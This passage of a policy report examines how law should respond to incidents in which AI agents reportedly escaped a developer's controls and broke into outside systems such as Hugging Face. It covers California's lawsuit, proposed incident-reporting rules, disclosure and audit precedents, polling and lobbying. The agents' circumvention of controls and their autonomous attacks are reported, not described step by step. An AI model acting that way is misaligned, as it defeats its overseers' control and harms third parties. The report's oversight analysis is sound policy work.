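On November 16 California sued OpenAI. The first page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. A public nuisance is an activity that endangers or seriously disturbs a whole community. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI created one by testing models in an environment it had not properly secured, though it knew the models were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 provides only for fines, which may be one reason he relied on older laws.

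OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. The objection about consistency is fair, since Anthropic and Google have also admitted to break-ins. It also illustrates a risk of voluntary disclosure, because a company that publishes more gives prosecutors more material to use. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

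The clearest public allegation that a company broke SB 53 concerns unpublished risk assessments, not incident reporting. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. If OpenAI made that promise in its safety framework, the attorney general could pursue this without proving that an incident met any definition.

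Criminal law is uncertain as well. A spokesperson for the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same attack, people would probably treat it as a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a reasonable argument for applying the act to developers and should test it. But courts would first have to decide whose intent counts when no person told the agents to break in. LawAI wants Congress to extend the act to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

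### Proposed repairs, and the danger of too many reports

California has begun to revise its definition. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 told the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control of the kind seen in the Hugging Face breach. LawAI responded with seven amendments to SB 53, in this order of priority:

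1. Make certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm: unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.
2. Let the Office of Emergency Services add further kinds of incident by regulation.
3. Cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training, whatever amount of computation they used.
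4. Require reports of near misses and of anything else that the developer believes matters for public safety, public health or national security.
5. Let the office demand records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine its systems with outside experts and publish the findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years.
6. Replace the summaries of internal-use risk with quarterly risk reports, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk rises well above the last reported level.
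7. Let the state share reports in confidence with the federal government and other states, and warn other developers that have the same weakness.

Under the first and third amendments, the Hugging Face case would clearly have been reportable, because agents had got around OpenAI's controls and attacked another company. Nobody would have needed to measure the prototype's training compute or estimate catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would also have been reportable in June, if OpenAI had noticed it then.

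The fifth would help most with the problem California describes in its lawsuit. The attorney general can already issue subpoenas, but SB 53 does not give the agency that receives incident reports the power to demand a technical investigation or a second report.

The rule on near misses looks weaker. LawAI argues that the rule creates no legal uncertainty because it depends on what the developer believes is important. That also makes it hard to enforce, since the state would have to prove that a company privately thought an event mattered and didn't report it. LawAI suggests that the EU reward companies that report, possibly with protection from sanctions, as aviation does. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that makes companies publish the records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a company's account, though the same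 records could teach attackers how to repeat what the agents did.

The wider the definition, the more reports an agency has to read. LawAI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic. If 20,000 of those were reportable each year, and an official spent one hour on each and worked 2,000 hours a year:

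20,000 / 2,000 = 10 full-time officials

If companies sent in thousands of trivial reports, officials would have time only for first readings, and a serious report could wait behind the rest. Detailed paperwork would also take engineers away from containing an attack. Arnold and Llerena would therefore allow a brief notice at first and a full report later, and let companies combine less urgent events in periodic reports.

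A badly designed reporting duty could reduce what companies know about risks. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it can report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for the assessments. They would also let companies report some findings anonymously, so that those that assess risks most thoroughly don't suffer for it.

These dangers apply to some of LawAI's proposals much more than to others, which is a reason to choose the categories carefully. "Circumvention of its developer's controls" could include an agent reading one file it was told to leave alone, which may happen thousands of times a year. Attacks on outside systems are much rarer. A duty to report them within days would have covered the attacks on Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Medicare portal. Even if all of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI admitted to had been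 such attacks, one official could have read the reports in two weeks.

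## What disclosure and audit rules achieved in other industries

No frontier AI law has been in force long enough for researchers to measure whether it makes AI safer. But for decades governments have required restaurants, factories and water suppliers to disclose information, and economists have studied the results. The evidence for the best-known success turned out to be weak. An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor is directly relevant to the Illinois law.

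### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection results, and from January 1998 inspectors issued letter-grade cards to post in the window. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results. That made this an unusually good test of disclosure.

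In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 restaurants and estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's score made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned 5 percent more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent. The fall in admissions matters most, because scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous once a low grade could hurt a business. More generous scoring would not have reduced admissions.

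Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the study's illness result in 61 percent of the debates it identified. The paper then checked that result using 26 years of hospital records, compared with five in the original study, and the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file.

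The longer records show a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which health researchers traced mainly to contamination at one egg ranch. It peaked around 1994 and 1995. Egg producers adopted stricter testing and vaccination, and infections fell throughout the region. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants. From 1997 to 1998, salmonella cases per 100,000 people changed as follows:

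Los Angeles County: from 20.0 to 16.1, a fall of 20 percent
Orange County: from 20.3 to 12.0, a fall of 41 percent

The original statistical model also had a flaw. It compared food poisoning with other digestive disorders, to allow for anything that affected hospital admissions in general. But it assumed that outside Los Angeles the two followed the same trend, when food poisoning was falling and the other disorders were rising. Ho and colleagues let the trends differ and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. These are the changes in the logarithm of admissions, where −0.19 is a fall of about 17 percent:

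Food poisoning: −0.19 in Los Angeles, −0.19 elsewhere, difference 0
Other digestive disorders: +0.08 in Los Angeles, +0.09 elsewhere, difference −0.01
Effect of the grades: 0 − (−0.01) = +0.01

With the same comparison region, the original model would have shown a 24 percent fall due to the grades. When Ho and colleagues instead compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, the corrected model still showed some benefit, but this too became statistically insignificant once they included campylobacter, one of the two leading causes of bacterial food poisoning.

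Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They agreed that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their kitchens at once. But infections in those counties began to fall well before 1998, and Ho and colleagues found no statistical sign of such spillovers. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader also warned that better methods could miss even a substantial effect in these data, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. Nobody has shown that the grades prevented illness, though they may well have prevented some.

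The reanalysis did not examine the results on scores and revenue, and there is other evidence that customers respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent. A prominent warning cut it by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to get a second.

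But customers can be responding to a bad measure. For *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable. Companies can also improve a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards for heart surgery left patients worse off overall because hospitals became choosier about whom they treated. A hospital that turns away the sickest patients will have fewer deaths, even if its surgeons are no better. An AI developer could similarly publish only the safety tests that its model is likely to pass.

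### Factories and water suppliers

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, which start in 1987, in the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting law sets no limit on pollution, so it resembles the disclosure rules in SB 53 more closely than most environmental laws do.

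The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, used EPA figures to put the decline in reported releases from 1988 at 42 percent, or nearly 1.5 billion pounds, for the chemicals on the original list. It attributed the decline mostly to productivity gains and better technology.

Some of the reported decline may not have happened. Factories estimate their own releases, and in the 1990s the EPA inspected only about 3 percent of the factories each year. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings.

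Even an accurate total can mislead when output changes. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tons of paint and releases 100,000 pounds of solvent. The next year, because of poor sales, it makes 700 tons and releases 70,000 pounds. It can truthfully report a 30 percent reduction, although it still releases 100 pounds per ton. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), which reported a telephone survey of factories, covered changes in production among the causes of reported reductions. AI incident counts can mislead in the opposite direction, because a developer whose agents do ten times as much work may report more incidents even if each task has become safer.

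These factories faced other pressures besides disclosure. The economist Linda Bui linked petroleum refineries' reports to census data on each plant and used differences between state regulations to separate the causes of the decline. She concluded that disclosure may have contributed to it but could not explain it alone.

The reports still contain real information. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) found that higher reported releases of several chemicals were associated with shorter pregnancies and lower birth weights, which would be unlikely if the reports were made up. But individual entries can be far too high or far too low. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it did not exist. The alarming figures had been on the EPA's website but had led to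 no public outcry or enforcement, so publication alone would not have protected anyone if the danger had been real.

In the 1990s, 14 states went beyond reporting and adopted "management-based" rules, which generally require a factory to study its use of toxic chemicals and write its own plan for reducing it. These rules are probably the closest precedent for AI safety frameworks, because the company writes the plan. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared about 31,000 plants and found that those under such rules reduced their releases more and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. This is encouraging for laws like SB 53, but the study measured releases with the same self-reported data. The incentives may also differ, because a factory that studies its use of solvents often finds a way to save money, while an AI developer that studies the risks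 of its next model may find only reasons to delay it.

Drinking water is a better example of disclosure that worked. From 1999, American water suppliers had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of safety standards. Large suppliers had to mail it to every customer, while smaller ones could publish it in other ways. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers between 1990 and 2003, and estimated in a 2008 paper that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

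Few people can choose their water supplier, so the threat of losing customers can't explain much of this. Managers may have feared complaints to local officials, or just the embarrassment of mailing bad news to every household in town. The reports were also easy to interpret, because each contaminant had a legal limit. The weakness is that the suppliers collected most of the samples themselves. Under the rule for coliform bacteria at the time, a large supplier broke the standard if more than 5 percent of a month's samples were positive:

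3 positive samples out of 40: 7.5 percent, a violation
The same 3, plus 20 extra clean samples: 3 / 60 = 5 percent, no violation

In a later paper with Katrina Jessoe, Bennear and Olmstead found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers did take extra samples for this reason. AI developers could do something similar whenever they can choose how many times to run a safety test and which runs to count.

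### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Outside audits are the usual remedy for unreliable self-reporting, but the audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the company does neither in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where highly polluting plants had needed yearly audits since 1996.

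Under the existing rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. In practice, a plant could buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. Duflo and colleagues hired independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements without warning. In one comparison, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73 percent of all readings just below the limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent of plants exceeded it.

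The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half to go through a different system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to do the work properly.
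3. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors.

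The plants' pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by under 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because the regulator was much more likely to threaten them with severe penalties. When it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close it or cut off its electricity over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time when a plant was above the limit but no more than one and a half times it.

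Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each part of the package contributed, because they introduced most of it at once. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They tentatively put the benefit at $7,300 per plant and the cost at $1,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and software now chooses the auditors so that officials have no say. 3ie, which funded the experiment, attributes the reform partly to wide agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system was not working.

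### Why the Illinois audits have the same weakness

Bullock thinks the yearly audits Illinois will require from 2028 are well designed, but warns that auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble, because the AI companies pay them. The law calls for auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist yet for AI. Bullock expects little except an uncertain threat of lawsuits to discourage companies from hiring lenient auditors.

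| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| The fee | Whatever the two agree | Fixed, later with a bonus for accuracy | Whatever the two agree, but it can't depend on the result |
| Repeat checks of the auditor's work | Hardly any | 20 percent of readings | None required |

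The Illinois rules on fees and financial ties stop a company from paying directly for a favorable report, but they do not stop an auditor from wanting to be rehired. Suppose an auditor has four AI clients that each pay $2 million a year, expects each to stay for five years if satisfied, and finds that one has ignored its own safety framework.

Cost of an honest report that loses this client: 5 × $2 million = $10 million
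Cost of a false report that comes to light and loses all four clients: 4 × 5 × $2 million = $40 million

If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, the false report has an expected cost of only $400,000. If the state rechecked a fifth of all audits and always caught a false one, the expected cost would be $8 million, and the false report would still be more profitable. If the state also assigned the auditors, an auditor would no longer lose a client by reporting honestly, and the honest report would be the better choice. But assignment without rechecks would give the auditor little reason to do expensive work that nobody would check. Duflo and colleagues likewise argue that the parts of their reform depend on each other.

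Illinois could not copy Gujarat's system unchanged. There are few frontier developers and few qualified auditors, so assigning auditors at random would make little difference. Learning how a developer trains and monitors its models could also take months, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's business. A state could instead choose an auditor for each developer for three years and pay for the work from the fee it already charges large developers. Rechecking would be harder to copy, because two experts who examine the same safeguards may disagree in good faith, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Rechecks would work best on factual questions, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised.

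Reputation might do more to keep auditors honest than it did in Gujarat, since a large accounting firm has a lot to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues are skeptical, because a few famous firms dominated credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis and still gave unreliable ratings. Some federal proposals would have an agency license AI auditors, which would at least let the agency remove the worst ones.

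### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the country had no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

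The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and warns others of dangers they may face. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

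Protection matters because the reporter is often the only person who knows about the mistake. A pilot who briefly flew at the wrong altitude, with no other plane nearby, will probably never be found out, so reporting it without protection brings only risk. When reporters are protected, filing a report helps protect the pilot in case someone did notice.

No controlled study shows how many lives the program has saved. Flying became much safer over the same decades for many reasons, including cockpit alarms that warn pilots when a plane is too close to the ground, which the FAA required after the TWA crash. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often near misses happen. The reports are useful because they reveal dangers that others can then avoid.

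An equivalent for AI would protect a developer, or an engineer, who promptly reported that an agent had tried and failed to escape a test environment. The break-in at Hugging Face would count as an accident under aviation's rules and get no protection. That limit is sensible, since developers need a reason to prevent attacks as well as to report them. The harder problem is finding an independent agency to collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order. A company might hesitate to tell CAISI about a weakness that another part of the department could use against it.

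### When companies alone hold the evidence

Bommasani and colleagues also look at industries in which companies knew about a danger long before the public accepted it. Tobacco is their worst example. Manufacturers drowned out independent research linking smoking to lung cancer, so smokers made their choices based on distorted evidence. Weaker federal rules overrode states' attempts to respond. For instance, a 1965 federal law required a mild warning on cigarette packs and barred states from requiring a stronger one. The companies eventually paid heavily in lawsuits, but only after smokers had died.

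Bommasani and colleagues' second case is the energy industry, whose own simulations predicted serious harm from climate change. They argue that independent assessment could have helped governments make better decisions earlier. Frontier AI companies also run the most important tests themselves and hold the results. But they have published warnings about their own models, and Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as energy companies.

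These histories can't show how much difference a disclosure law would have made. Many people kept smoking after the evidence was public, and oil consumption kept rising after scientists everywhere agreed about the climate. Information alone didn't secure the early internet either. Computer scientists described its security problems openly in the 1970s, but nobody had a duty to fix them, and in 1988 a graduate student's experimental program got out of control and spread to 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day.

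### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions for success

The cases where disclosure or auditing changed what companies did tend to share four conditions: comparable measures, readers who can act on them, independent checks, and penalties. Frontier AI does not fully meet any of these conditions.

Water suppliers and factories had measures that meant the same thing everywhere, such as milligrams of a pollutant per liter. Training compute is comparable in this way, but it measures the size of a training run, not its danger. Developers choose many of their own safety tests and decide how to run them, so a 5 percent failure rate at one company may be worse than 20 percent at another. Regulators could fix part of this by requiring a few common tests with fixed procedures. They would have to change the tests often, because models can learn the answers.

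A diner in Los Angeles can avoid a restaurant with a C for hygiene, but someone who reads that a model might help a terrorist make a virus gains nothing by switching to another model. The people who can act on such a report are regulators, insurers and perhaps large business customers. Gujarat is therefore a better precedent for frontier AI than Los Angeles, since its audit reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Publication still matters, partly because it lets voters see whether the regulator is doing its job.

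Independent checks exist or are on the way in the EU, Britain and Illinois, but none includes a routine second check of the auditor, which helped make auditors in Gujarat report more honestly.

The penalties vary most from place to place. SB 53 provides only for small fines, while the European Commission can take a model off the market, much as the Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. But that regulator rarely imposed severe penalties on plants just over the limit, so they had little reason to clean up even when audits were accurate. If AI regulators act only after a spectacular failure, developers with mediocre safeguards will have just as little reason to improve them.

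## What the public wants: surveys, elections and lobbying

Legislators deciding whether to strengthen AI laws consider both what voters want and who funds campaigns. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want safety rules for AI companies. In November 2026, voters gave control of Congress to the party more inclined to pass such rules, though AI probably decided few races.

### What people tell pollsters

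Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of the 1,202 American adults it surveyed in late September 2026 supported requiring companies developing AI to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. Asked what AI companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that, the day before the results came out, President Trump had announced an agreement on voluntary safety measures in place of new federal rules.

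In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust politicians. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party.

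Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but even among Republicans 61 percent wanted more. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. That is an argument for independent auditors and standards bodies, though an elected government would still have to give them their powers.

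People outside the United States also want AI regulated. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and only 43 percent thought existing laws were adequate. Americans disagree, often along party lines, about whether to work with other governments. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 and found that about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

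### How the wording changes the answer

AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half called promoting innovation "extremely" or "very" important. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey conducted just over a week earlier, 1,007 likely voters answered the question "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Only 12 percent chose innovation, and 76 percent chose safety.

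The two results are compatible, because a person who cares a lot about both goals could rate both highly in the AP-NORC survey but had to pick one in the other. Opponents of regulation can truthfully quote the first result and supporters the second.

The answer options a survey offers also matter. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults about building a new data center in their area and included a neutral option. Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March and found much more opposition.

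| Subject | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | AP-NORC: about half call it extremely or very important | *Trump and AI*: 12 percent put it ahead of safety |
| Competition with China | AP-NORC: slightly under half call it extremely or very important | Quinnipiac: 69 percent call staying ahead important |
| A local data center | Annenberg: 49 percent oppose, 21 percent support, 30 percent neutral | Quinnipiac: 65 percent oppose |

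The neutral option may explain most of the difference on data centers. Among Annenberg's respondents who took a side, the share opposed was

49 / (49 + 21) = 70 percent

The difference on China probably comes from the scale, if Quinnipiac's 69 percent includes people who called it only "somewhat" important.

Some survey questions are more leading. In a September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, 63 percent said yes when asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users" (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). Because the question listed these examples, even respondents who had never thought about such dangers read about them before answering.

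Many respondents know little about the subject. In Annenberg's survey, 22 percent had heard little or nothing about AI, and probably far fewer people have heard of a safety framework or a compute threshold. A poll can still show which way the public leans, especially when pollsters get the same answer with different wording. Quinnipiac's question is a fairly good test because it mentions a downside. But a respondent who supports "independent safety standards" has not chosen between the audits Illinois requires and a licensing system, and might feel differently if the downside were a delayed medicine and not just slower AI development.

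### Which kinds of transparency people find useful

Few of these polls ask what information people would actually use. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people in several countries between October 2025 and April 2026. They included 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Everyone rated the importance of 13 features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one. The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. For ordinary users, the averages were

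Importance 82 − availability 47 = a gap of 35 points

The gap for builders was about half as large, because they rated the features about as important as users did but were much more likely to say they had them. 28 percent of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers.

Only 29 percent of users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73 percent of builders and 68 percent of policymakers. A law that makes developers publish such documents therefore mostly informs experts.

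Smith and colleagues also described situations in which people might use AI and asked which three features would help most. For an everyday question, people mostly chose sources, a plain explanation and an indication of the system's confidence. When the question was about health, the share of users who wanted to know the system's limits rose from 12 to 44 percent. Only 4 percent chose independent audits. Users rated all 13 features, including audits, as important, but an audit of the developer doesn't help someone decide whether to believe one answer about a medicine. When builders had to choose between AI models instead, the share picking at least one oversight or accountability feature rose from 56 to 77 percent.

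The sample does not represent the public, because Smith and colleagues recruited most users through a website that pays people to take surveys, and most policymakers through personal contacts. The study also measures what people notice rather than what exists. Of the 400 participants, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available, and the calculation leaves them out.

### The midterms and the data center votes

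On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centers helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

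In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That seems to support the larger role, but a lifelong Democrat could give that answer without ever having considered voting Republican. The question also combined AI with data centers, so it counted people worried about their electricity bills. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) take a position between the two in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, and it fits the evidence best. They think AI probably affected votes through other issues, such as the economy and the feeling that government serves the rich.

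The local ballot measures are clearer evidence, since people voted on data centers directly. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These places are not a random sample, because measures usually reach the ballot where many residents already object to something. Even so, the result is lopsided, and some of the measures were in conservative areas.

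These votes were about the local effects of data centers, not frontier safety. Opponents talk mostly about utility bills, water and pollution, which residents can judge for themselves. A construction ban can slow a company down, but it doesn't reveal anything about the company's models or make them safer. No ballot offered a vote on safety testing, so perhaps people used the one form of control over AI that they had.

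Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reads the midterms as a vote for AI guardrails. Trahan is a Democratic member of Congress and has an interest in that reading. The polls do show that people want guardrails, but AP-NORC's figures on trust suggest that voters had not endorsed the Democrats in particular to write them.

### Who spent money, and what happened to their candidates

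Most of the AI money in the elections went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, based on federal filings up to November 6. Of that, groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules or less industry influence spent $44.4 million.

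| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
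| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's money politically toxic | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The last two groups claimed 11 wins out of 11, but both had opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so those wins involved only ten losing candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. Public First's results also suggest that party mattered more than money. It backed candidates of both parties who shared its views on AI, and nearly all of those who lost were Republicans.

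The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in which Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost in June. Fortune (2026) points out that observers had expected the winner, Micah Lasher, to beat Bores anyway, and that Lasher got $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Sponsoring a frontier AI law can attract well-funded opposition, but it evidently doesn't end a political career, since Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's backing.

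### Lobbying on state laws and preemption

Companies also lobbied on the bills themselves, and they took different positions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable European or federal arrangements as complying with California's rules. It is hard to say how much anyone spent on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because lobbying reports generally list a company's total spending and the bills it worked on, but not the amount spent on each.

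*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports that lobbyists for the largest technology companies sought the broadest preemption of state AI laws they could get. They usually argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, specifically regulated companies that develop or deploy AI. That weakens the argument for now, though the number of such laws could grow quickly.

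Few voters want full preemption, which would bar states from regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Only 16 percent supported full preemption, while half would let states act until Congress passes federal rules and another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Congress has not overridden the state laws so far, and the Senate's rejection of the 2025 moratorium was a heavy defeat for the companies that wanted it.

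### Whether the money undermines democratic control

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. It warns that this small group is drowning out everyone else as governments decide how to regulate AI. It recommends stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the rules that keep super PACs independent of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited political spending by companies and billionaires.

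Defenders of this spending can argue that lobbying and campaign ads are lawful ways to take part in politics, and that legislators need to hear from people who understand the technology. Both sides also spend money. Brad Carson, who founded Public First, told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85 percent of public opinion than $100 million and 15 percent. He seems to have been right, since the industry's favored candidates lost the close races in the midterms.

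The money may still have had influence despite the losses in close races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which super PACs give fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to buy or reward loyalty. Spending millions against one legislator can also discourage others from sponsoring similar bills. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear Leading the Future less after its defeats, but the group had more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

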